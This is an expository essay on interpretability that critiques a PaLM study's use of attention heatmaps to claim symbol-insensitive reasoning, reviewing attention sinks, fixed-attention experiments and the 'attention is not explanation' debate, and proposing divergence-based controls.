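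Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh therefore had no attention measurements for exemplars with missing or altered patterns. If attention had changed visibly when they altered the equations but not when they altered the symbols, the contrast would have supported both claims. If it had stayed the same in both cases, the most likely explanation would have been that the heatmaps are insensitive to most changes.

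A suitable comparison could scramble the equation into something like = 9 4 + 5, which would keep all the tokens but remove the pattern. Deleting the equations would shorten the exemplars, so the strips would no longer line up. The wrong equations from the solve-rate experiments, such as 5 + 4 = 7, have the right length, but they are still equations, so using them would only change the symbols again.

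The researchers also judged the similarity of the strips by eye and gave no correlation or other measure of it. Any two prompts with mostly the same words will produce somewhat similar strips, so it would help to know how much the attention varies for reasons unrelated to symbols. The researchers had already run each prompt with three orderings of the exemplars, so they could have matched up the tokens, measured how much a new order changed the scores, and compared that with the effect of the Greek letters. A second test question would have provided another baseline.

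Even a numerical comparison would have been difficult, because the tokens in the two strips don't match one to one. The normal maths exemplars contain about 45 two-digit numbers, and each loses a token when a Greek letter replaces it, so the version with letters is about 45 tokens shorter by the time the test question begins. The score for the letter that replaces 15 could be compared with the score for the 1, the score for the 5, or the larger of the two. The appendix doesn't explain how the plots deal with this.

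In the printed exemplars for the candle question, the normal version is missing several words and digits, so that 21 − 15 = 6 appears as "2 - 5 =", while the version with Greek letters is almost complete. The tokens may be missing only from the plot. If they were also missing from the prompt, the two versions differed in more than their symbols.

Other researchers can't easily check any of this. *Transformer models* lists PaLM as closed source and available only through an API. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh published their code and prompts, so others can repeat the solve-rate experiments with OpenAI's models, but those models were also available only through an API. To repeat the attention analysis, other researchers would have to use a different model whose weights are public, and a different result wouldn't show that the original was wrong.

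### The more cautious version of 2023

In the 2022 paper, Madaan and colleagues described the attention for the two prompts as nearly identical. In the main text of the 2023 version, they call it "similar". They also removed the remark that attention can "reveal instances where model reasoning is identical" and the heatmaps that averaged over all heads and layers.

They didn't weaken the conclusion to the same extent. In 2022, they wrote that the matching attention indicated that the model "presumably" works in a similar way with both prompts. In 2023, they dropped the qualification and wrote that it indicates "a consistent reasoning mechanism".

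Both versions note that researchers disagree about whether attention can explain a model's behaviour, but the new Appendix G is more careful. In it, Madaan and colleagues call interpretations of attention weights "at best, approximate indicators of the model's decision process" and say readers should not mistake them for a precise description of the mechanism. They see the attention analysis as additional support for the solve rates. In the limitations section, they say they did not study how the layers interact and that using closed models may make their results harder to reproduce and generalise.

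The warnings are about using attention weights in general. They don't cover two limits of the appendix: each heatmap shows a single question, and none shows altered patterns. The captions still present the Greek letters as evidence that the model is sensitive to patterns.

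## Why attention might look the same anyway

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh took the near-identical heatmaps as a sign that PaLM is insensitive to the exact symbols. At least three other explanations are possible. The heads may attend to the same positions regardless of which symbols are there, or they may attend to the same positions but copy different information from them. The attention may also have changed in ways that the heatmaps were too coarse to show. Measurements that the researchers didn't report could help distinguish these explanations.

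| Explanation | Weights of single heads after the symbol swap | Weights after scrambling the equations | Outputs of heads after the symbol swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction: heads respond to a symbol's role | Same | Change | Similar |
| Fixed layout: heads attend by position, to punctuation or to the first token | Same | Same | May differ |
| Different contents: heads copy different values from the same places | Same | May change | Differ |
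| Blunt measure: averages and maxima hide the changes | Change in some heads | May change | Differ in those heads |

More than one of these alternatives may be true, since PaLM's heads needn't all work in the same way. The limits of the importance scores already support the idea that the measure is blunt, but the other two alternatives need more explanation.

### Same weights, different contents

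Suppose a head reads the words "5 toys" in Shawn's exemplar and gives a weight of 0.7 to the number and 0.3 to "toys". After the swap, it gives the same weights to "α toys". The value vector is (1, 0) for the 5, (0, 1) for α and (0, 0) for "toys". The two outputs are

$$0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(0,0)=(0.7,\,0)$$

$$0.7\,(0,1)+0.3\,(0,0)=(0,\,0.7)$$

A heatmap of the weights would be identical for the two prompts, yet the outputs have nothing in common.

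If a later head's score depends on the sum of the two entries, the score is 0.7 in both cases and the attention stays the same there too. If the score depends only on the first entry, it drops from 0.7 to 0. Even if the attention weights are identical in every layer, the difference could still reach the answer through the values.

PaLM's answers suggest that this happened to some extent. Some of its maths outputs contained Greek letters that must have come from the exemplars, and attention is the only route from the exemplars to the output. If the attention weights were the same for both prompts, the values must have carried the difference.

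This doesn't rule out abstraction. A model that could reason about any symbol would probably need heads that find the right position by its role and copy whatever symbol is there. Changing the symbols would change these heads' outputs but not their attention weights.

### Replacing the weights with averages

The case for a fixed layout begins with a 2022 experiment in which Hassid and colleagues replaced each head's attention weights with averages. They tested BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a version with 12 layers of 12 heads and a larger one with 24 layers of 16 heads.

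Scores fell by 8% on average when the weights of all heads were replaced, but hardly fell when only half of the heads were replaced, and some models even improved slightly. The researchers also removed the heads' contribution altogether. The table shows the scores of the smaller RoBERTa, out of 1. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the heads' contribution that remained with average weights.

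| Task | No heads | Average weights | Original weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 58% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 64% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 25% |
| Which words are names? | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 91% |
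| What part of speech is each word? | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 100% |

The shares are rough, because the scores have only two decimals, but they differ widely between tasks in a way the 8% doesn't show. On several tasks RoBERTa did well without any attention, so fixing the weights could lower its score only a little. Attention mattered a great deal for finding names, and fixed weights preserved almost all of its benefit. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is closer to reasoning, fixed weights preserved only about a quarter of what attention added. Hassid and colleagues also write that no score fell by more than 20%, but RoBERTa lost a third of its score on the grammar task. They may have meant 20 points out of 100.

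The average weights followed fairly simple patterns. In about 90% of the heads, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the markers at the start or end of a passage (a head can do both). Averages from a different set of texts worked just as well. Heads of this kind would produce the same heatmap for numbers, Greek letters or nonsense.

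The models' performance dropped more when they had to fill in missing words, the task closest to what PaLM does. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on that task, because the performance of ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, dropped less. But ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words to begin with, so its performance also had less room to drop.

### Fixed attention in left-to-right models

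Later experiments used decoders, the same left-to-right type of model as PaLM. *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) trained models with about 500 million parameters from scratch. In some of them, each head used the same attention weights for every input, computed either from random vectors or from one fixed passage of text. These models averaged 48.0% and 50.0% respectively on seven language-understanding tasks, compared with 51.9% for ordinary attention and 39.9% for guessing. A model that exchanged no information between positions scored 40.0%. It seems that models need to pass information between tokens, but on such tasks it matters less whether each head's attention weights depend on the input.

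The results were very different on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. Accuracy was 22.9% with ordinary attention and between 1.3% and 1.4% with fixed attention. When Xue and colleagues fixed the weights only in every other layer, accuracy recovered to between 20% and 22%, so the layers with ordinary attention could make up for the fixed ones.

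Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found a similar divide with small models trained on one task at a time. Models with fixed, random mixing weights added ten-digit numbers perfectly and classified reviews slightly better than a standard transformer. But when given a list of up to 30 pairs and asked for the partner of one item, they were right only 11% of the time, while the standard transformer was always right.

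When PaLM fetches the 8 and the 4 from the crocodile question, it does something like looking up an item in a list. Fixed attention weights could hardly be enough for that, because the numbers are in different places in each question. But the heatmaps don't show this lookup. They show only attention from the new material back to the exemplars, which are the same for every test question, so fixed attention weights might be enough there. PaLM could therefore have many heads that depend heavily on numbers but don't show up in the heatmaps.

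Both studies trained models to use fixed attention weights, whereas PaLM learned with ordinary attention. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested a model closer to PaLM's situation. They took Qwen3-4B, an already trained open-weight decoder, and identified the heads whose attention varied least between inputs. Replacing the attention weights of 10% of the heads with their averages, without further training, changed accuracy on five tasks by between −1.13 and +0.33 percentage points, with a mean of −0.37. The losses grew when they replaced 20% or 30%.

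They also trained smaller models, with 124 million parameters. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.77% when done halfway through training and by 8.2% when done after training. Apparently, a finished model makes some use of the variation even in its steadiest heads, but can learn to do without it.

The steady heads in these small models were mostly in the earlier layers and tended to spread their attention widely. The printed heatmaps all come from layers in the lower half of PaLM, so if PaLM was similar, they show the part of the model where fixed attention is most common. The strips were also brighter towards the test question, as expected from heads that attend more to nearby tokens.

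These experiments make it plausible that a fair number of PaLM's heads have a fixed layout, but they don't show how many. Even Hassid and colleagues' results show only that BERT models can still work when half their heads ignore the input, not that those heads normally ignore it.

### Attention sinks

Heads with a fixed layout often attend to the first token. Many large models begin every text with a marker that only indicates where the text starts, and many of their heads give this marker most of their attention. Xiao and colleagues named such a token an attention sink and found that deleting the first few tokens from a model's memory makes it break down on long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention,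 and 83% in one layer.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of attention heads that place more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token on average. In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the share was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

The most common explanation starts from the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head can still keep its output close to zero by giving its weight to a token with a very short value vector. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the first token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the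 longest.

According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, the best evidence for this account is that sinks shrink or disappear when designers give heads another way to stay idle. They can add a gate that turns down a head's output, or change the softmax so that the attention weights needn't add up to 1. The survey also notes that the account doesn't yet explain how sinks develop during training, or why some form at later tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) goes further, arguing that softmax models need sinks, at least for tasks in which they should respond only to a trigger.

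Other work examines how the first token attracts so much attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a token's vector, to a single layer where they abruptly appear. Earlier studies had linked these activations to attention sinks.

Barbero and colleagues suggest that idle heads might also be useful because they limit how much information each layer of attention mixes between tokens. With too much mixing, all the vectors become alike. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They found the first pattern in Llama. To check the second, they trained small models and found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens and many more with longer ones.

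They also changed a single word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they left out the marker at the start. This edit is very close to a symbol swap, and the result suggests that a model with strong sinks would show only muted changes after many small edits, whether or not they involved a symbol. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a model always trained with the marker may work badly without it. In one of their small models, removing it raised the prediction error (the loss) from 2.69 to 7.56.

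Sinks can make the heatmaps for the two prompts look alike. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token with both prompts, at least 80% of its attention is the same, and no other token can have a weight above 0.2. The head's attention to the exemplars' symbols is part of that remaining 0.2 and barely shows in an average over heads.

### PaLM's growing attention to the first token

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also plotted PaLM's attention to the first token and found that it was greater in the higher layers. In their caption, they suggest that PaLM may be attending equally to the rest of the sequence, "indicating an evolving global representation". They wrote this in 2022, before the term "attention sink" existed, although researchers had already described idle heads in BERT.

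The plot doesn't show whether the other tokens received equal attention. A head that gives the first token 0.8 could divide the remaining 0.2 evenly among 400 tokens, at 0.0005 each, or give all of it to the 5 in Shawn's equation, and the first token's score would be the same.

The first token also can't hold a representation of the prompt. In a left-to-right model it can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, attention never updates it with information from other tokens. PaLM begins every text with the same marker, so at any given layer the marker's vector is the same whether the exemplars contain numbers or Greek letters, and a head that attends only to the marker gets no information about the exemplars.

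More likely, PaLM's heads were increasingly idle in the higher layers. If so, the rise means that a growing share of the attention plotted for those layers is little evidence of how PaLM uses the exemplars. But the middle layers of Llama 3.1 had the weakest sinks, so sinks don't strengthen steadily with depth in every model. And without the lengths of PaLM's value vectors, we can't be sure that attending to the first token left the heads' outputs close to zero.

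Some recent work is closer to the original interpretation. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the output. In some of these models, sinks also form on parts of the image, and a sink later in the sequence can collect information from the tokens before it. The opening marker can't do this because no tokens precede it. At most, the weight a head gives the marker could serve as a signal, because it determines how much weight is left for the other tokens. That weight can depend on the whole prompt, but the information would be in the attending token, not the marker.

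### The missing control

An experiment to decide between the explanations could compare the normal exemplars with three altered versions: one with Greek letters, one in a different order, and one with scrambled equations such as = 9 4 + 5. The last two comparisons are necessary, and the heatmaps lacked them.

The researchers already had prompts with reordered exemplars and others with shuffled reasoning. Shuffling the reasoning clearly lowered accuracy, so if attention had looked the same even for those prompts, that would have been a reason to doubt the heatmaps.

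The comparison should be made separately for each head, with a number in place of a visual impression. One suitable number is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of weights are. If a token gives weights $p_i$ to the earlier tokens in one prompt and $q_i$ to the matching tokens in the other, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

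Terms with a weight of zero count as zero. The result is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if the two sets have no token in common. Averaging over the attending tokens gives one value per head. Li and colleagues used almost the same calculation as one way to find steady heads. They measured how far each input's weights were from the average over all inputs, which for two inputs is exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

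The following example uses invented weights to show a head attending from the word "grow" in the crocodile question to three tokens in Shawn's equation.

| Exemplars | First number or letter | Plus sign | Second number or letter | Divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Greek letters | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Different order | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Scrambled equation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 |

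This head would be good evidence for the researchers' view. Greek letters change its attention less than a new order does, while scrambling changes it a lot. If the value for scrambling were also about 0.03, the head would probably have a fixed layout. If the value for Greek letters were 0.37, the head would depend on the symbols, and an average over many heads could have hidden that dependence.

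Attention sinks would distort these values unless the researchers allowed for them. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token with both prompts, and the remaining 0.2 moves from the 5 to the plus sign. The divergence is only 0.2, although the head now attends to a completely different token in the exemplar. If the first token is excluded and the other weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the divergence is 1. It would be best to report both values, since a head that gives most of its attention to the first token may have little effect on the answer, even when the rest of its attention moves.

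The tokens in the compared prompts also have to match. Exemplars with only single-digit numbers would solve this for the symbol swap, provided each Greek letter is a single token. The reordered and scrambled versions move tokens to new positions, so one would calculate the divergence twice, once between the same tokens and once between the same positions. A head that follows position would look stable only in the second calculation.

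With 2,048 heads, a 5% threshold would produce about 100 false alarms, so it would make sense to select heads on half of the test questions and check them on the other half. An open model such as Qwen3-4B would suit this test.

Even this control compares only attention weights, so it would miss heads that copy different contents from the same positions. One could detect those by comparing the heads' outputs in the same way, using an ordinary distance between vectors. A more direct test would run the model on the Greek exemplars while forcing every head to use its attention weights from the normal exemplars. If Greek letters still appeared in the answers, the values alone would be enough to produce them.

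## The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights can explain before anyone compared those in PaLM. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh cite a 2019 paper from each side in their appendix. Both papers are about small recurrent classifiers, which differ from PaLM in relevant ways.

### Different weights, same prediction

Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their attention weights and treated the brightest words as the reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) examined this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter if they explained the answer, and that moving the attention to other words should change the answer.

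Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the output layer makes its prediction from the weighted sum. They trained these models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

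They compared the attention weights with two measures of importance. The gradient of a word shows how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in that word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score shows how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. To compare two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows the average tau between attention and gradients, with a range where it differed between classes. The last column is for a simpler model that computes each word's vector from that word alone.

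| Task | Recurrent model | Word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive? (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball? (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Does the patient have diabetes? | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

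A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients ranked a little over two thirds of the word pairs in the same order, compared with half expected by chance. Leave-one-out scores agreed with attention about as weakly. On most tasks the two importance measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention, so noise in the measures is probably not the whole explanation. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network is the cause, because the hidden state at one word can contain information from the entire text. A large weight on the hidden state at "waste" is therefore not the same as a large weight on the word itself. Agreement was much higher for the word-by-word model, which is consistent with their suspicion.

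In the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but still gave almost the same prediction. The predicted probabilities could shift by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, using natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69 instead of 1.

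In one film review, the recurrent model gave a lot of attention to "waste" and put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01. A search for alternative weights found a set that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. Every dataset contained many texts for which very different weights gave practically the same output. The clearest exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably revealed the diagnosis and moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

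For example, suppose the hidden states at three words contribute 2, 2 and 1 to the score for a negative review. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 1.9, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, although most of the attention has moved to another word. Ties like this are likely if the recurrent network has spread the same information over several hidden states.

Jain and Wallace list several limits of their study. Gradients are not a "ground truth" for importance, the attention layer might never produce the weights the search found, and a text may contain more than one sufficient reason for a prediction. They also did not test translation or any other task in which the model generates text.

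### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen separately for each text don't belong to any model that could have produced them. The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the search could vary all 179 weights while keeping one number nearly constant. Even if a second set of weights would explain the prediction equally well, the first explanation wouldn't be wrong for that reason.

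They ran four tests of their own on classification tasks with two possible answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine a model's misses and false alarms into one number (1 is perfect). The sentiment task, SST, uses single sentences from film reviews. In the anaemia task, the model classifies a patient's anaemia as acute or chronic.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
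|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

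The first test replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news tasks that are not in the table, this lowered the scores by less than 0.01, so the models had hardly needed attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both tasks from the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One was the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST, although it was borderline by the same standard.

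Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without the search. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed greatly between these runs, which makes the search's results for these patients less impressive.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the word-by-word model, which processes each word without its neighbours, as a diagnostic. They replaced its attention weights with frozen ones from the recurrent model. It did better on all four tasks with these weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's attention therefore contains information about which words matter, even for a model that has no access to the hidden states.

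Finally, they trained a second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original model $b$, and the second measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on attending differently. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this method has to work with one set of parameters for all texts.

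The adversaries had considerable success. On IMDB, one had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905. On Diabetes, however, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the size of the effect reported in the earlier paper "a considerable exaggeration". They also point out that the adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the word-by-word model, and were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB. Anaemia was an exception, perhaps because a few telling words made it hard for the adversary to move far from the original weights.

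The adversaries show that predictions don't determine attention, because two models can make the same predictions with very different attention. But an adversary is a separate model with its own parameters. It may reach its predictions by attending to other words, but this doesn't show that the original model's attention misrepresents how the original model works.

### Faithful to the model or plausible to a reader

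Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what the explanation is for. They distinguish plausible explanations, which readers find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. If plausibility is enough, a second possible explanation doesn't count against the first, and the right test is to ask people, which neither paper did. If the explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternative weights should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the only correct explanation.

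The two can differ in practice. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) showed annotators 100 examples with a model's original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. The table shows how often the annotators said yes and how often the model was right.

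| Task and weights | Words judged relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22% | 24% |

On film reviews, the original attention weights looked sensible, but the model did almost as well with weights that made no sense to the annotators. The original weights were therefore plausible but not very faithful. In question answering, however, the model needed the words that the annotators considered relevant.

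A more recent definition makes faithfulness easier to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) starts from the informal idea that an explanation should reflect the model's actual reasoning, which it traces to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), and replaces it with two conditions. The importance scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model, within some tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for that kind of intervention. Jain and Wallace's search tests the first condition but probably violates the second, because no model in their study had trained with freely chosen attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection.

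The PaLM study makes a claim about how the model works, so its attention heatmaps need to be faithful to the model's actual computation. The date task counts against them under the first condition, because accuracy dropped on that task and the heatmaps showed no sign of it.

### Matching weights and matching mechanisms

In 2019, Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention while keeping the text the same, and found that the output often stayed the same. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh did the reverse. They swapped symbols in the text, found that the attention stayed the same, and inferred that the mechanism did too.

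Jain and Wallace found, roughly, that different attention weights can produce the same output, just as 4 + 6 and 7 + 3 both make 10, so we can't work out the weights from the output. The PaLM argument makes a different mistake. It infers from matching attention weights that the computation is the same, but the value vectors can still differ, just as 4 + 6 and 4 + 3 both begin with 4 but are different sums. The earlier result therefore doesn't refute the PaLM argument.

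In the recurrent classifiers, attention could vary a fair amount without changing the answer. If that is also true of PaLM, similar answers alone would not explain the near-identical heatmaps, and the match between them would be a separate finding that needs its own explanation. But the finding would also matter less for understanding how PaLM reaches its answers, because different attention might have led to the same ones.

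Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as evidence that attention can act as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests support a narrower claim, because they concern whether a classifier's weights pick out useful words. None of the tests compares two texts that receive the same weights, so they can't show that equal weights mean equal processing. The test with random seeds would have been the most useful to copy, because it provides the kind of baseline that the heatmaps lacked.

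The theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the debate and finds "no definitive theoretical support for either side".

### From recurrent classifiers to generative transformers

The most general point carries over to PaLM, because the weights alone can't determine the prediction in either kind of model.

Changing attention weights without changing the output is harder in a transformer than in a recurrent classifier. A recurrent network moves information between words before its attention layer, so that layer can often read the same information from several places. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Changing the weights in one layer also changes the vectors that all later layers work with, whereas in the recurrent classifiers it affected only the final output.

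Vashishth and colleagues compared the effect of shuffling attention weights across several tasks. In a recurrent model, shuffling lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on IMDB, but from 75.7% to about 35% on SNLI. In translation between English and German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.3 to 1.6. They attribute the difference to the source of the query. A model that classifies a single text uses the same learned query for every text, so its attention works like a set of volume controls on the words. When the task involves a second text, either given to the model or being written by it, the query depends on that text. In BERT and the original transformer, where each token has its own query, shuffling substantially lowered performance on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts.

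Dong and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the equal-weights test for generative models, training small decoders with fixed, random mixing weights. On Wikipedia text, these models had about 2.6 times the perplexity of a standard transformer. A second variant computed attention weights from the input as usual but kept the query and key matrices at their random starting values. Its perplexity was only about a third higher than the standard model's, and it looked up items in a list with 97% accuracy. Text prediction apparently needs attention that responds to the input, though much of the benefit doesn't require learned queries and keys. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, then, attention in generative models is at least worth examining.

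Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a closer counterpart to the random-seed test in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained GPT-style models of 2 to 12 layers from different starting values, 50 times for each smaller design and 5 times for each 12-layer one. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of every other run. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity in an 8-layer model was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to have more influence than stable heads in the same layer.

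This doesn't affect the comparison of two prompts, because both used the same trained PaLM. But it limits what the comparison could show about language models in general. If PaLM is like these much smaller models, a second PaLM trained on the same data might attend quite differently to the long maths prompts, especially in its middle layers, even if it solved the same problems.

The other two tests are harder to transfer. A word-by-word model could use PaLM's attention weights on the exemplars as its guide, but the exemplars are the same for every test question, so they wouldn't help it tell one question from another. In principle, one could build an adversary by training a copy of a small open model to give the same answers while attending differently to the exemplars. Success would show that the task doesn't require a particular pattern of attention to the exemplars, but it wouldn't show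 whether the original model treats α like 5.

### Moving attention in GPT-2, OPT and Llama

A more direct approach is to shift attention in a generative model and observe the effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this with GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They first measured how quickly attention declines with distance. In GPT-2, the average weight on a token 50 places back was about 90% lower than on a token 5 places back, and in OPT it was about 79% lower.

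Dangal and Shakya wanted to know whether this decline makes it harder for a model to use its context. They suspected that function tokens, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, pass information along over longer distances. If so, more attention to these tokens should help. They therefore added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

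$$w'_j=\frac{e^{s_j+B_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i+B_i}},\qquad B_j=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried values of $\delta$ up to 2. At $\delta = 2$, the average attention to function tokens 5 places back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 1B. The paper reports these as increases of 16% and 24%, which are relative to small starting values and are not shares of total attention.

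The table shows the largest effects at any distance, in percentage points. Seeds are repeated runs on different samples of text.

| Model | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (at best +0.33) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40 tokens, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | −5.03 at 10 tokens |

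The results did not follow the prediction, except at short distances in OPT. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does rather than causing it. In their view, function tokens matter because of what the model computes at those positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. A head that gave 30% of its attention to function tokens would then give them 76%, so a rise of 16 to 24% is surprisingly small. OPT's starting value also equals its average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have mixed function tokens with others. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at a distance of 5, and they acknowledge that the attention may not have moved at the longer distances where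 they looked for an effect.

What the percentage points measure is also unclear. They are changes in "degradation", which the paper formally defines as the decline of attention with distance. The description of the experiment gives no separate measure of the models' predictions. If the figures refer to attention, they don't show whether the models' behaviour changed.

In a separate experiment that did measure behaviour, the models read four facts about people with invented names, and Dangal and Shakya checked whether the correct name ranked above the other three when the text called for it. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama 1B in 58.5%, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-2 did worse than chance at every distance. Dangal and Shakya consider the gap between OPT and Llama their best evidence that the decline of attention doesn't determine retrieval, because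 Llama's attention declines faster. But one would expect this gap if the decline did matter, since OPT kept more of its attention and retrieved more names.

A better argument for their view is that both models improved as the fact moved further back, even though attention to distant tokens is lower. OPT went from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80. This is still not decisive, because moving the fact also changed the spacing between the four facts.

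For the PaLM study, these experiments are most relevant to how attention divides between patterns and text. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh treat these shares as "a reasonable proxy" for importance. That assumption would be safer if giving a group of tokens more attention reliably increased their influence, but Dangal and Shakya found no sign of this in three of their four models. However, they applied the same bonus to every head, so it may have helped a few heads while disrupting others.

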